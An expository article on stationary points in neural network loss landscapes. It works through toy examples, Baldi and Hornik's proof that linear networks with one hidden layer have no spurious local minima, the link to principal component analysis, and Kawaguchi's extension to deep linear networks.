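# Saddle points in neural network loss landscapes: from Baldi and Hornik's linear networks to Kawaguchi's deep networks and embedded smaller networks

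## What are stationary points, and when is one a saddle?

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what it computes. Training searches for weights that make the loss, a measure of error on a set of examples, as small as possible. Treating the loss at each setting of the weights as a height gives a surface called the loss landscape. Most training methods move downhill on this surface in small steps, so where they end depends on the places where it is level. A level place may be the bottom of the deepest basin or of a shallower one. It may also be a saddle, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others.

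Theorems about stationary points exist mainly for linear networks, a very simple kind. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved for one class of linear networks that every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the result to linear networks with more layers.

### Weights, layers and the loss

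A network's first layer multiplies the input vector x by a matrix of weights, W_1, so each unit in the layer receives a weighted sum of the entries of x. In most networks, the unit then applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function such as the logistic curve 1/(1+e^(−u)), which maps any number u to a value between 0 and 1. The next layer multiplies the results by a matrix W_2, and so on up to the output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden because the training examples specify values for the output units but not for the units in these layers. The width of a layer is the number of its units.

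Given training inputs x_i with targets y_i, the squared loss of a network f is

L = ½ Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − y_i‖².

The factor ½ only simplifies the derivatives, and some authors leave it out. The gradient of L is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the weights, and points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent therefore repeatedly subtracts from each weight w a small multiple of the corresponding derivative, w ← w − ε ∂L/∂w. Backpropagation computes these derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule from the output layer back to the input. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method widely known.

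A linear network has no activation functions. Its output is W_N···W_1 x, where N is the number of weight matrices, so it has N−1 hidden layers. (Kawaguchi uses H for the number of hidden layers, N−1, whereas *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2022) uses H for the number of matrices, N.) The product W_N···W_1 is the end-to-end matrix. The loss landscape of a linear network has many of the features that make real networks hard to analyse, although, as Baldi and Hornik noted, people often thought linear units uninteresting because one matrix could do the same job. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) still uses linear networks as a tractable model of how deep networks train.

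The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. A product of matrices never has higher rank than any of its factors, so the rank of the end-to-end matrix is at most the width of the narrowest layer, including the input and output layers. The symbol r_max denotes this upper bound. An orthogonal projection is a matrix that sends every vector to the nearest point of a fixed subspace. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, 0) is an orthogonal projection of rank one.

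### Stationary points and curvature

A stationary point, or critical point, is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. If gradient descent lands exactly on one, it stays there, because each step is proportional to the gradient.

The function f(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has derivative 12x(x+1)(x−2), so its stationary points are x = −1, 0 and 2. The global minimum is at x = 2, where f = −32. The point x = −1, where f = −5, is a local minimum because all nearby points are higher, but it is spurious because its value is above the global minimum. The point x = 0 is a local maximum. A local minimum can have flat directions, since it requires only that no point in some neighbourhood be lower. For example, every point on the line x = 0 is both a local and a global minimum of f(x, y) = x².

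A saddle point is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The standard example is the origin of x² − y², which rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis.

The usual way to classify a stationary point is to look at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the matrix reverses the vector. At a stationary point, a step of length t along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by ½λt², plus terms in t³ and higher powers, so λ measures the curvature in that direction. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if one is negative, the loss falls on both sides along its eigenvector. For x² − y², the eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

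When the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, it may not be enough to distinguish a minimum from a saddle. At the origin, x² + y⁴ and x² + y³ both have a Hessian with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the origin is the global minimum of the first function and a saddle of the second, which falls as y becomes negative. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give a simpler example, x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum.

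Much of the later theory relies on the distinction between strict and non-strict saddles. A saddle is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, as with x² − y². It is non-strict if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, as with x² + y³, where the function decreases only through terms of third or higher order. Kawaguchi calls non-strict saddles "bad" saddles. A method that uses only the gradient and the Hessian cannot distinguish a non-strict saddle from a local minimum with flat directions.

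### Two toy networks

Both kinds of saddle occur in linear networks small enough to work out by hand. Take one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights a and b, and a single training example whose input and target are both 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Its partial derivatives are b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1). Both are zero when ab = 1 or when a = b = 0. The points with ab = 1 form a hyperbola of global minima, where the loss is 0. The only other stationary point is the origin, where the loss is ½.

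The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off it. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1. This matrix has eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue −1 and eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue +1, so the origin is a strict saddle. Substituting these directions into the loss confirms this. Along a = b = t the loss is ½ − t² + ½t⁴, which falls at first as t moves away from 0, and along a = −b = t it is ½ + t² + ½t⁴, which rises.

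Now add a second hidden layer, also with one unit, so that N = 3 and the loss becomes

L(a, b, c) = ½(abc − 1)² = ½ − abc + ½(abc)².

The expansion has no terms of first or second order, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin. The loss is below ½ when abc is between 0 and 2 and above ½ when abc is negative, so the origin is a non-strict saddle.

The extra depth makes the loss flatter near the saddle at the origin. Both networks have a loss of 0.5 there, but with every weight at 0.1 the loss is about 0.490 in the first network and about 0.499 in the second. Along the line where all weights equal a small t, the size of the slope is of order t in the first network and t² in the second, so gradient descent leaves the neighbourhood of the second saddle much more slowly.

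The three-weight network has other stationary points with loss ½. Its gradient has components bc(abc − 1), ac(abc − 1) and ab(abc − 1), which all vanish when at least two of the weights are zero. If a = b = 0 and c is not zero, the only nonzero entries of the Hessian are the two mixed derivatives in a and b, each equal to −c, and the eigenvalues are c, −c and 0. Either c or −c is negative, so the point is a strict saddle. By symmetry, each coordinate axis consists of strict saddles except for a non-strict one at the origin, and the loss is constant along the axis. Two weight settings can therefore compute the same function, with the same loss, but differ in whether the Hessian can be used to find a direction of descent.

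For a chain of N single weights, the first term after the constant is minus the product of all N weights. This term has degree N, so it affects the curvature at zero only when N = 2. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (Bah et al., 2019) proves that for N weight matrices of any size, the all-zero point is a strict saddle if N = 2 and a non-strict saddle if N ≥ 3, provided that XYᵀ is not zero, where the columns of X and Y are the training inputs and targets. If XYᵀ were zero, the inputs would carry no linear information about the targets, so the best linear prediction would be zero everywhere and the all-zero point would be a global minimum.

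### Why a linear network has a non-convex loss

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Convex functions are comparatively easy to optimise because every stationary point is a global minimum. The squared loss is convex as a function of the end-to-end matrix. For example, if p is the product ab, the loss ½(p − 1)² is a parabola in p. The loss is not convex as a function of the separate weights, even though the network computes only a linear function of its input.

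The reason is that many weight settings give the same product. Let C be any invertible matrix of the right size, and insert C and its inverse between two layers:

W_2 W_1 = (W_2 C)(C⁻¹ W_1).

In a linear network, we can multiply one layer's weights by an invertible matrix C and the next layer's by its inverse without changing the output for any input. Baldi and Hornik noted at the start of their paper that the weights are therefore never unique. In the two-weight network, C is a nonzero number, and the substitution replaces a with a/C and b with bC. This moves a minimum along the hyperbola ab = 1, so the minima have a flat direction. At (1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the direction for the zero eigenvalue is tangent to the curve. Because the substitution is linear and reversible and doesn't change the loss, it takes stationary points to stationary points, saddles to saddles,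 and strict saddles to strict saddles.

Choosing C = −I, where I is the identity matrix, rules out convexity. This flips the sign of both matrices, so if (W_1, W_2) is a global minimum, (−W_1, −W_2) is too. At their midpoint, both matrices are zero, so the network outputs zero. If the loss were convex, it would be no higher there than at the two minima, which is possible only if predicting zero for every input is already the best possible fit. In the toy network, for example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have loss 0, and their midpoint is the saddle, with loss ½. The same argument works for a deeper network if we flip the signs of two neighbouring matrices and keep the others fixed.

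Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a shorter proof of non-convexity that starts from the saddle at the all-zero point. If a linear network has two or more weight matrices, the gradient of its loss is always zero at that point. If the loss were convex, the point would therefore be a global minimum. So the loss cannot be convex if the zero map is not optimal.

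A non-convex loss need not have spurious local minima. For example, ½(ab − 1)² is non-convex, but its only stationary points are the global minima on the hyperbola ab = 1 and a saddle at the origin. Without convexity, though, there is no general guarantee that a loss has no spurious local minima, so one has to examine its stationary points.

### Local minima as a worry of the 1980s

The lack of a guarantee troubled Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), who introduced backpropagation. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, they observed that with linear units and no hidden layer the error surface is a bowl with one minimum, but that networks with hidden units risk getting stuck in local minima. They trained networks hundreds of times on exclusive-or, the task of giving output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and met what they described as a local minimum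 in only two runs. In both runs, the output was right for two of the four input patterns and was still 0.5 for the other two after 6,587 presentations of each pattern. They concluded that the problem was "irrelevant in a wide variety of learning tasks".

Those two runs may not have found a local minimum in the sense defined above. Further training made the weights larger without improving the output, so the weights had not settled at a point. Training on a long, nearly level slope would look much the same. An experiment of this kind shows that training stalled, but not whether it reached a stationary point or, if it did, which kind.

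In the following year's article, Rumelhart and colleagues still listed local minima as the method's "most obvious drawback", but they reported that networks very rarely got stuck in poor ones. They had seen this only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested, without proof, that adding a few more connections creates extra dimensions in weight space, which provide paths around the barriers.

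Sontag and Sussmann (1989) wrote in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* that many experimenters had found training sets on which backpropagation got stuck in local minima. A common reply was that gradient descent reaches such minima from only a small region of starting weights, or that the resulting networks classify correctly anyway. Sontag and Sussmann also showed that, contrary to folk knowledge, a network without hidden units can have spurious local minima. Their counterexample used a single output unit with four weights and a threshold, and 125 training examples with binary inputs and targets. The unit's activation function was tanh, a rescaled logistic curve. With a linear unit, the squared error on each example is a convex function of the weights, and a sum of convex functions is convex. With tanh, the errors on individual examples are not convex, and when their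 minima lie far apart, their sum can have more than one local minimum. This network has only one layer, so its non-convexity comes entirely from the activation function, whereas in a multilayer linear network it comes entirely from the multiplication of layers.

Baldi and Hornik wrote that simulations had led several people to believe that local minima did not seriously affect descent methods, either because training found global minima or because the local ones were good enough in practice. They noted the "complete absence, to this date, of any analytical result" supporting this belief, and thought that was reason enough to study the linear case carefully. They also cautioned that even in a landscape without spurious local minima, gradient descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle. They thought this unlikely in practice, partly because backpropagation usually updates the weights after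 one or a few examples, in a direction that differs from the true gradient.

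## What did Baldi and Hornik prove about networks with one hidden layer?

Baldi and Hornik considered a linear network with n inputs, one hidden layer of p units and n outputs, where p is no larger than n. Its end-to-end matrix is W = W_2W_1, where W_1 has p rows and n columns and W_2 has n rows and p columns. They left out the factor ½, so their loss is

E = Σ_i ‖y_i − W_2W_1x_i‖².

Baldi and Hornik proved that E has, "up to equivalence, a unique local and global minimum", and that all its other stationary points are saddles. Equivalent weight settings differ only by an invertible matrix C and its inverse inserted between the layers, so many weight settings reach the minimum, but they all compute the same function.

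### The data and the assumptions

The argument uses the training examples only through four sums of products: Σ_XX = Σ_i x_ix_iᵀ, Σ_YX = Σ_i y_ix_iᵀ, its transpose Σ_XY, and Σ_YY = Σ_i y_iy_iᵀ. Here ᵀ denotes the transpose, which exchanges rows and columns. Baldi and Hornik call these sums covariance matrices, although they are not averaged over the examples.

If the hidden layer put no limit on the rank of W, the best choice would be the matrix of ordinary least-squares regression, R = Σ_YXΣ_XX⁻¹. Its predictions Rx_i have covariance

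RΣ_XXRᵀ = Σ_YXΣ_XX⁻¹Σ_XY,

and this matrix is Σ, on which the whole classification rests. Because Σ is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors u_1, …, u_n of length 1 at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue λ_i measures how much the regression's predictions vary along u_i.

Baldi and Hornik assumed that Σ_XX is invertible and that Σ has full rank with distinct eigenvalues, λ_1 > λ_2 > … > λ_n > 0. They considered this condition mild, and random data satisfy it with probability one. Zhou and Liang later showed in *Critical Points of Neural Networks* (2017) that every local minimum is global even without this condition.

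The proof has four steps, which the 1989 paper calls Facts. Some of the derivations below follow *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (Baldi and Lu, 2011), which gives shorter arguments that also work for complex numbers.

### Facts 1 and 2: each matrix separately

Suppose W_2 is fixed. The network's outputs are then linear in the entries of W_1, so E is a sum of squares of linear expressions and is convex in W_1. Setting its derivatives to zero gives the equation of Fact 1,

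W_2ᵀW_2W_1Σ_XX = W_2ᵀΣ_YX,

and every solution minimises E for that W_2. Starting from a solution, a change of W_1 to W_1 + D raises the loss by exactly Σ_i ‖W_2Dx_i‖². If W_2 has full rank p, this is positive for every nonzero D. The loss is then strictly convex in W_1, with a unique minimum at

W_1 = (W_2ᵀW_2)⁻¹W_2ᵀR.

Fact 2 is the same statement with the roles exchanged. For a fixed W_1, the loss is convex in W_2, and the minimising matrices are the solutions of

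W_2W_1Σ_XXW_1ᵀ = Σ_YXW_1ᵀ.

If W_1 has full rank, the solution is unique.

A stationary point has to satisfy both equations, so each layer there minimizes the loss with the other held fixed. Changing one layer alone can't lower the loss, and any downhill path has to change both. At the saddle of the two-weight network, for example, changing only a or only b leaves the loss at ½.

### Fact 3: the end-to-end matrix at a stationary point

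Multiplying the equation of Fact 1 on the right by Σ_XX⁻¹ turns it into

W_2ᵀ(W − R) = 0.

Every column of W − R is therefore perpendicular to every column of W_2. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the column space of W_2, which is the set of all outputs that W_2 can produce. Then P(W − R) = 0, or PW = PR. But W = W_2W_1, so the columns of W already lie in this space and PW = W. Hence

W = PR.

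So at any stationary point the network computes the least-squares prediction and then projects it onto a subspace of dimension at most p. The only remaining question is which subspaces can occur.

The equation of Fact 2 supplies the answer. Multiplied on the right by W_2ᵀ, it becomes WΣ_XXWᵀ = Σ_YXWᵀ. Substituting W = PR gives PRΣ_XXRᵀP = PΣP on the left and Σ_YXRᵀP = ΣP on the right, so PΣP = ΣP. The left-hand side equals its own transpose, so the right-hand side must too, and the transpose of ΣP is PΣ. Therefore

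PΣ = ΣP.

In other words, the projection commutes with Σ. Most projections do not commute with a given matrix; for example, the projection onto the line through the origin and (1, 1) does not commute with the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

### Fact 4: one class for each set of eigenvectors

In coordinates along the eigenvectors u_1, …, u_n, the matrix Σ is diagonal with entries λ_1, …, λ_n. If p_ij are the entries of P in these coordinates, the (i, j) entry of PΣ is p_ijλ_j and that of ΣP is λ_ip_ij. Since PΣ = ΣP, (λ_i − λ_j)p_ij = 0. The eigenvalues are distinct, so p_ij = 0 whenever i and j differ, and P is diagonal. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so each diagonal entry equals its own square and must be 0 or 1. If W_2 has full rank, exactly p of the diagonal entries are 1.

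The column space of W_2 is therefore the span of p of the eigenvectors of Σ. Let I be the set of their indices and U_I the matrix with those eigenvectors as its columns. Two full-rank matrices form a stationary point exactly when, for some I and some invertible C,

W_2 = U_I C and W_1 = C⁻¹U_IᵀR.

The matrix C drops out of the product, which is U_IU_IᵀR.

The loss at these points has a simple formula. Let tr denote the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Expanding the square gives

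E = tr Σ_YY − 2 tr(WΣ_XY) + tr(WΣ_XXWᵀ).

When W = PR, both of the last two traces equal tr(PΣ), so

E = tr Σ_YY − tr(PΣ).

For a projection onto the eigenvectors in I, tr(PΣ) is the sum of their eigenvalues, and

E = tr Σ_YY − Σ_{i∈I} λ_i.

Each eigenvector the network uses lowers the loss by its eigenvalue. The loss is therefore lowest when I = {1, …, p}, which selects the eigenvectors with the p largest eigenvalues.

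A stationary point with the lowest loss of all stationary points is a global minimum only if a global minimum exists, and some functions keep decreasing without ever reaching one. The loss here does reach one, because with the best W_1 for each W_2 it depends only on P, and the projections of rank at most p form a closed and bounded set, on which any continuous function attains its minimum.

### Why every other full-rank choice is a saddle

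Suppose I is some other set of p indices. It then contains an index j and leaves out an index k with λ_k > λ_j. Baldi and Hornik tilt the chosen eigenvector slightly towards the missing one, replacing u_j with

ũ_j = (u_j + εu_k)/√(1 + ε²),

where ε is small. The division keeps the length at 1, and ũ_j is still perpendicular to the other chosen eigenvectors. They keep C as it was and give W_1 its best value for the new W_2. Both matrices then differ only slightly from the originals when ε is small.

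Because W_1 is optimal for W_2, the formula E = tr Σ_YY − tr(PΣ) still applies, although the new point is not stationary. Only the contribution of the tilted vector to tr(PΣ) changes. It was λ_j, and it is now

ũ_jᵀΣũ_j = (λ_j + ε²λ_k)/(1 + ε²).

The loss has fallen by

ε²(λ_k − λ_j)/(1 + ε²),

which is positive for every nonzero ε. There are therefore lower points arbitrarily close to the original one, and it is not a local minimum. Nor is it a local maximum, since W_2 has full rank and any change to W_1 alone raises the loss. So it is a saddle.

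For small ε, the loss falls by approximately ε² times the gap between the two eigenvalues. This decrease is second order in ε, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and the saddle is strict. However, the curvature is weak when the gap is small.

### Matrices of lower rank

At some stationary points where W_2 has rank r < p, exchanging eigenvectors cannot lower the loss. For example, a network with three hidden units might use only u_1 and u_2. No unused eigenvector has a larger eigenvalue than these two, so tilting either of them toward an unused one would not help. The network could still lower its loss by using u_3 as well.

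Baldi and Hornik use a different two-step argument for all such points. After a suitable choice of C, the matrix W_2 consists of r eigenvectors followed by p − r columns of zeros. The last p − r rows of W_1 are multiplied only by those zeros, so they have no effect on the output. A slight change to these rows can give W_1 full rank p without changing W or the loss.

W_1 now has full rank, so by Fact 2 the loss is strictly convex in W_2 and has a unique minimum. The minimising matrix has rank p, because Σ_YX is invertible, but the current W_2 has rank r, so the two matrices are different. By strict convexity, even a very small step from W_2 towards the minimum lowers the loss. The first move and this step can both be as small as we like, so the original point is not a local minimum.

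The loss also rises somewhere nearby. If one of the two matrices is nonzero, a suitable change to the other raises the loss, by the exact formula for the increase given in Facts 1 and 2. If both are zero, the loss rises when W is given a small value that predicts the targets with the wrong sign. Points of lower rank are therefore saddles as well, which completes the proof.

The second move requires Σ_YX to be square and invertible. Zhou and Liang avoided this condition by constructing an explicit change that raises the rank of W_2 by one and adds the next eigenvector.

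### An autoencoder with two inputs

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, so y_i = x_i. If the hidden layer is narrower than the input, the network has to compress the data. For an autoencoder, R is the identity matrix and Σ = Σ_XX, and at a stationary point W is a projection.

Take two training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and one hidden unit, so n = 2 and p = 1. Then Σ = diag(4, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Its eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, and tr Σ_YY = 5. The stationary points fall into three classes:

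| Eigenvector used | W_2 (column) | W_1 (row) | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 5 | Saddle |
| Second | (0, c) | (0, 1/c) | 4 | Saddle |
| First | (c, 0) | (1/c, 0) | 1 | Global minimum |

Here c is any nonzero number. A network that keeps only the first coordinate reproduces (2, 0) exactly and maps (0, 1) to (0, 0), so its squared error is 1. A network that keeps only the second coordinate maps (2, 0) to (0, 0) instead, so its squared error is 4.

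From the second class, tilting the eigenvector (0, 1) towards (1, 0) by ε gives the unit vector (ε, 1)/√(1 + ε²) and the loss

5 − (4ε² + 1)/(1 + ε²) = 4 − 3ε²/(1 + ε²).

The loss is about 3.97 at ε = 0.1 and 2.5 at ε = 1, where the vector has turned by 45 degrees. It keeps falling towards 1 as ε grows, so the tilt that leads out of the saddle also leads down to the global minimum.

The two-move argument for lower rank is simplest at the all-zero point. We can first set W_1 = (0.1, 0) without changing the output, because W_2 is still zero. Moving W_2 to (0.1, 0) then lowers the loss to 4(1 − 0.01)² + 1, or about 4.92.

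The example also shows that convexity in each matrix separately doesn't guarantee reaching a global minimum. Baldi and Hornik suggested an algorithm that alternately solves for the best W_1 and the best W_2. Each step solves an easy convex problem and never raises the loss. But if the algorithm starts with W_2 = (0, 1), the best W_1 is (0, 1), and the best W_2 for that W_1 is (0, 1) again, so the algorithm stays at the saddle with loss 4. A random starting point would almost certainly have some component along the first axis and avoid this.

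### How many saddles there are, and how many ways down

Each choice of p eigenvectors from the n available gives one class of full-rank stationary points, so there are 120 classes when n = 10 and p = 3. One class is the global minimum and the other 119 are saddles. Sets of two, one or no eigenvectors add 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 classes of lower rank, all saddles.

In *Linear Learning*, a conference paper on the same results, Baldi (1988) remarked that these saddles are harder to escape when their loss is lower, because they have fewer directions of escape. He thought the large number of saddles could be a problem for simple gradient descent, but said more simulations were needed to find out how much this mattered in practice.

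For autoencoders, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, turned the remark into an exact count. If the network uses ℓ eigenvectors with indices i_1 < … < i_ℓ, the number of independent descending directions is

(i_1 − 1) + (i_2 − 2) + … + (i_ℓ − ℓ) + (p − ℓ)(n − ℓ).

The terms in i count the pairs of a chosen eigenvector and a missing one with a larger eigenvalue. Each pair gives one direction, in which the chosen eigenvector tilts toward the missing one. The last term is zero at full rank. At lower rank, each of the p − ℓ unused dimensions of the hidden layer can start to represent any of the n − ℓ missing eigenvectors. In the example with diag(4, 1), the formula gives 2, 1 and 0 directions at the losses 5, 4 and 1.

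For an autoencoder with ten inputs, three hidden units and eigenvalues 10, 9, …, 1, the same formulas give:

| Eigenvectors used | Loss | Descending directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 30 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 49 | 21 |
| 1, 2 | 36 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 29 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 28 | 0 |

The weight space has 60 dimensions. At the saddle with loss 29, the loss decreases along only one independent direction, and by only one unit.

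Baldi's remark holds for any single exchange, since replacing an eigenvector the saddle uses with an unused one of larger eigenvalue lowers both the loss and the number of descending directions. It does not hold for every pair of saddles, because the loss depends on the sizes of the eigenvalues, while the number of descending directions depends only on their order. Suppose n = 5, p = 2 and the eigenvalues are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The saddle that uses u_1 and u_5 has loss 9 and three descending directions, while the one that uses u_2 and u_3 has a higher loss, 13, but only two descending directions.

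The count is zero only at the global minimum. The counted directions have negative curvature, so every saddle of a linear autoencoder with one hidden layer is strict under the assumptions above.

### The link with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis is a standard statistical method for summarising data with many variables. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction perpendicular to the first in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in decreasing order of eigenvalue, and a data point's coordinates along them are its principal components.

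At the global minimum, a linear autoencoder projects its input onto the first p of these directions. Training it by gradient descent is therefore one way to do principal component analysis, although Baldi and Hornik pointed out that established algorithms for computing eigenvectors are more efficient. The theorem also gives the trained network's error on a new input, which is the squared distance from that input to the subspace of the first p directions.

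When the targets differ from the inputs, the network first computes the regression's predictions and then applies the same analysis to them. This is why the relevant matrix is Σ rather than the covariance of the inputs or targets.

Each hidden unit corresponds to a principal component when C is the identity, but Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a C that looks random, so that each hidden unit carries a mixture of components. They took this to be the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to principal components, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. When C is the identity, the weights of the first hidden unit form the leading eigenvector, which Erkki Oja had also obtained in 1982 for a single linear unit that learns by a Hebbian rule, one that strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

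Kunin and colleagues showed that adding a common penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights, removes most of this ambiguity. The penalty restricts C to rotations and reflections, so a singular value decomposition of W_2, a standard matrix factorisation, recovers the individual principal directions. However, the network then leaves out every direction whose eigenvalue is smaller than λ.

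Without a penalty, the weights can keep moving even after the network reaches a global minimum. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, studied training by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. When p < n, the reconstruction errors at a global minimum are all perpendicular to the principal subspace, so the gradient for W_1 is zero on every batch, but the gradient for W_2 generally is not. The W_2 gradient is perpendicular to the columns of W_2, so each step makes them slightly longer. Over many steps W_2 grows and W_1 shrinks while the function stays nearly the same, until the loss surface becomes too steep for the step size. The global minimum is unique only up to equivalence, so it forms a large surface in weight space, and training can drift along that surface in a preferred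 direction.

Before Baldi and Hornik, Bourlard and Kamp (1988) had shown in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* that a singular value decomposition of the data gives an autoencoder's optimal weights directly, without backpropagation. The underlying result on the best approximation of a matrix by one of lower rank goes back to Carl Eckart and Gale Young in 1936. Baldi and Hornik added a description of all the other stationary points.

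Bourlard and Kamp also concluded that nonlinear hidden units are useless for this task. With p hidden units and a linear output layer, the matrix of the network's outputs has rank at most p, whatever the hidden units do, so the network's squared error on the training set cannot be lower than that of the best rank-p approximation. This bound does not imply that training a nonlinear autoencoder leads to the linear solution. *Nonlinear autoassociation is not equivalent to PCA* calls that inference a common misperception and argues that autoencoders with nonlinear hidden layers behave differently from linear methods and can outperform them in extracting features and classifying data.

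### Constrained weights, more layers and nonlinear units

The proof relies on both matrices being free to vary, so the theorem can fail if they are tied together or some of their entries are fixed. Baldi conjectured in 1988 that local minima might arise in a network with a hidden layer if some of its connections were missing or had fixed weights. Baldi and Lu later listed it as a misconception that linear networks never have local minima, and noted that networks with restricted connectivity can have them.

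A second case is an autoencoder with tied weights, in which W_1 has to be the transpose of W_2. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that such a network can have local minima that are not global if the data do not vary in every direction. A small example shows how this happens. Let the only training input be (2, 0), and let the single hidden unit have the weight vector w = (0, c) in both layers. The output is then zero and the loss is 4, whereas w = (1, 0) would give a loss of 0. Changing w to (δ, c) makes the loss

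4 + 4(c² − 2)δ² + 4δ⁴.

If c² > 2, this loss is above 4 for every nonzero δ, so the point is a spurious local minimum. A small first weight lets the input through to the hidden unit, but the large second weight sends most of the signal to the wrong output. If the two layers' weights can vary separately, the same point is a saddle. Setting W_1 = (δ, c) and W_2 = (c²δ, c) gives a loss of 4 − 4c²δ² + 4c⁴δ⁴, which is below 4 when δ is small and nonzero.

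Baldi and Hornik described several extensions of their result. Adding a constant term to each unit leaves the result essentially unchanged, because subtracting the means from the inputs and targets has the same effect. They also wrote that the main features of the landscape "hold true in the case of linear networks with several hidden layers", but their paper does not prove this. Baldi's conference paper gives a one-paragraph argument in which the matrices on either side of the narrowest layer are multiplied together to obtain a network with one hidden layer. But the argument does not show that every small change to the two products can come from small changes to the separate matrices, and Kawaguchi's proof for deep linear networks did not appear until 2016. Baldi and Hornik wrote only that a rigorous extension "seems more difficult" for networks with sigmoid units, whose activation function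 is an S-shaped curve like the logistic function.

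## How did Kawaguchi extend the result to deep linear networks?

Baldi and Hornik's remark about networks with several hidden layers had no complete proof for 27 years. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi proved that linear networks of any depth have no spurious local minima. Every saddle is strict in networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks also have non-strict saddles, which account for most of the proof's difficulty.

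### How a remark became a conjecture

Baldi and Hornik stated the extension as fact. Baldi did the same in a conference paper, where he merged the matrices on either side of the narrowest layer. He noticed that a saddle of the merged network may not give a saddle of the deep network, because the two networks' gradients are very different, but he saw no such problem for local minima.

Baldi and Lu returned to deep networks two decades later. They proved that the loss is convex in any one matrix when the others are fixed, and gave a formula for the best middle matrix in a network with five matrices. They also compared a network with layers of 10, 5, 3, 5 and 10 units to one with layers of 10, 3 and 10. Both have the same optimal function, but Baldi and Lu warned that the landscapes may differ, and they proved nothing about local minima in the deeper network. *Qualitatively characterizing neural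 network optimization problems* (2014) nevertheless described deep linear regression as a problem with saddle points in which every minimum is global.

Kawaguchi credits Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville with drawing attention to the gap. In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), they pointed out that the 1989 paper had stated the deep result without proof. Kawaguchi then stated that result as a two-part conjecture: convexity in each matrix, which Baldi and Lu had settled, and the absence of spurious local minima, which was still open.

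Kawaguchi showed that merging matrices is not a sufficient argument, because two parameterisations can represent the same functions and have different local minima. The example is a product of three matrices in which every entry is either 1 or the same weight w, and which multiplies out to 2w² + w³. This function has a local minimum at w = 0, although it falls without limit as w becomes more negative. The merged version is a single free number a, which can take the same values but has no local minimum. The example ties the weights together, so it does not contradict the conjecture.

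### The theorem and its conditions

Let d_x and d_y be the numbers of inputs and outputs, and let p be the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Theorem 2.3 of *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* assumes that Σ_XX and Σ_XY have full rank, that d_y ≤ d_x, and that Σ has d_y distinct eigenvalues. For any number of hidden layers of any widths, the squared loss then has four properties:

- (i) It is neither convex nor concave.
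- (ii) Every local minimum is a global minimum.
- (iii) Every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle.
- (iv) If the product W_{N−1}···W_2 has rank p at a saddle, the saddle is strict.

The product in part (iv) leaves out the first and last matrices, so with one hidden layer there is nothing left to multiply. Kawaguchi defines this empty product as the identity matrix, which has rank p, so part (iv) covers every saddle of such a network. By Corollary 2.4, networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, but networks with two or more also have saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

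Baldi and Hornik's result required as many outputs as inputs and a hidden layer no wider than either. Kawaguchi's theorem drops both restrictions. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018) later reached the same conclusions (no spurious local minima and only strict saddles) under much milder assumptions in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*.

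The conference reviews of *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* suggest that the proof was hard to check. Only one of the six reviewers claimed to be an expert, and that reviewer called the linear result a significant contribution. Another thought the proofs were correct as far as they could see, and a third could not follow the proof of part (ii). A fourth asked for a simpler proof and sketched a possible approach. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) gave a much shorter proof with fewer assumptions in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, so the theorem no longer depends on the original argument.

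*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the linear theorems as historically important because they gave early, though not strong, evidence that local minima are global in practical networks.

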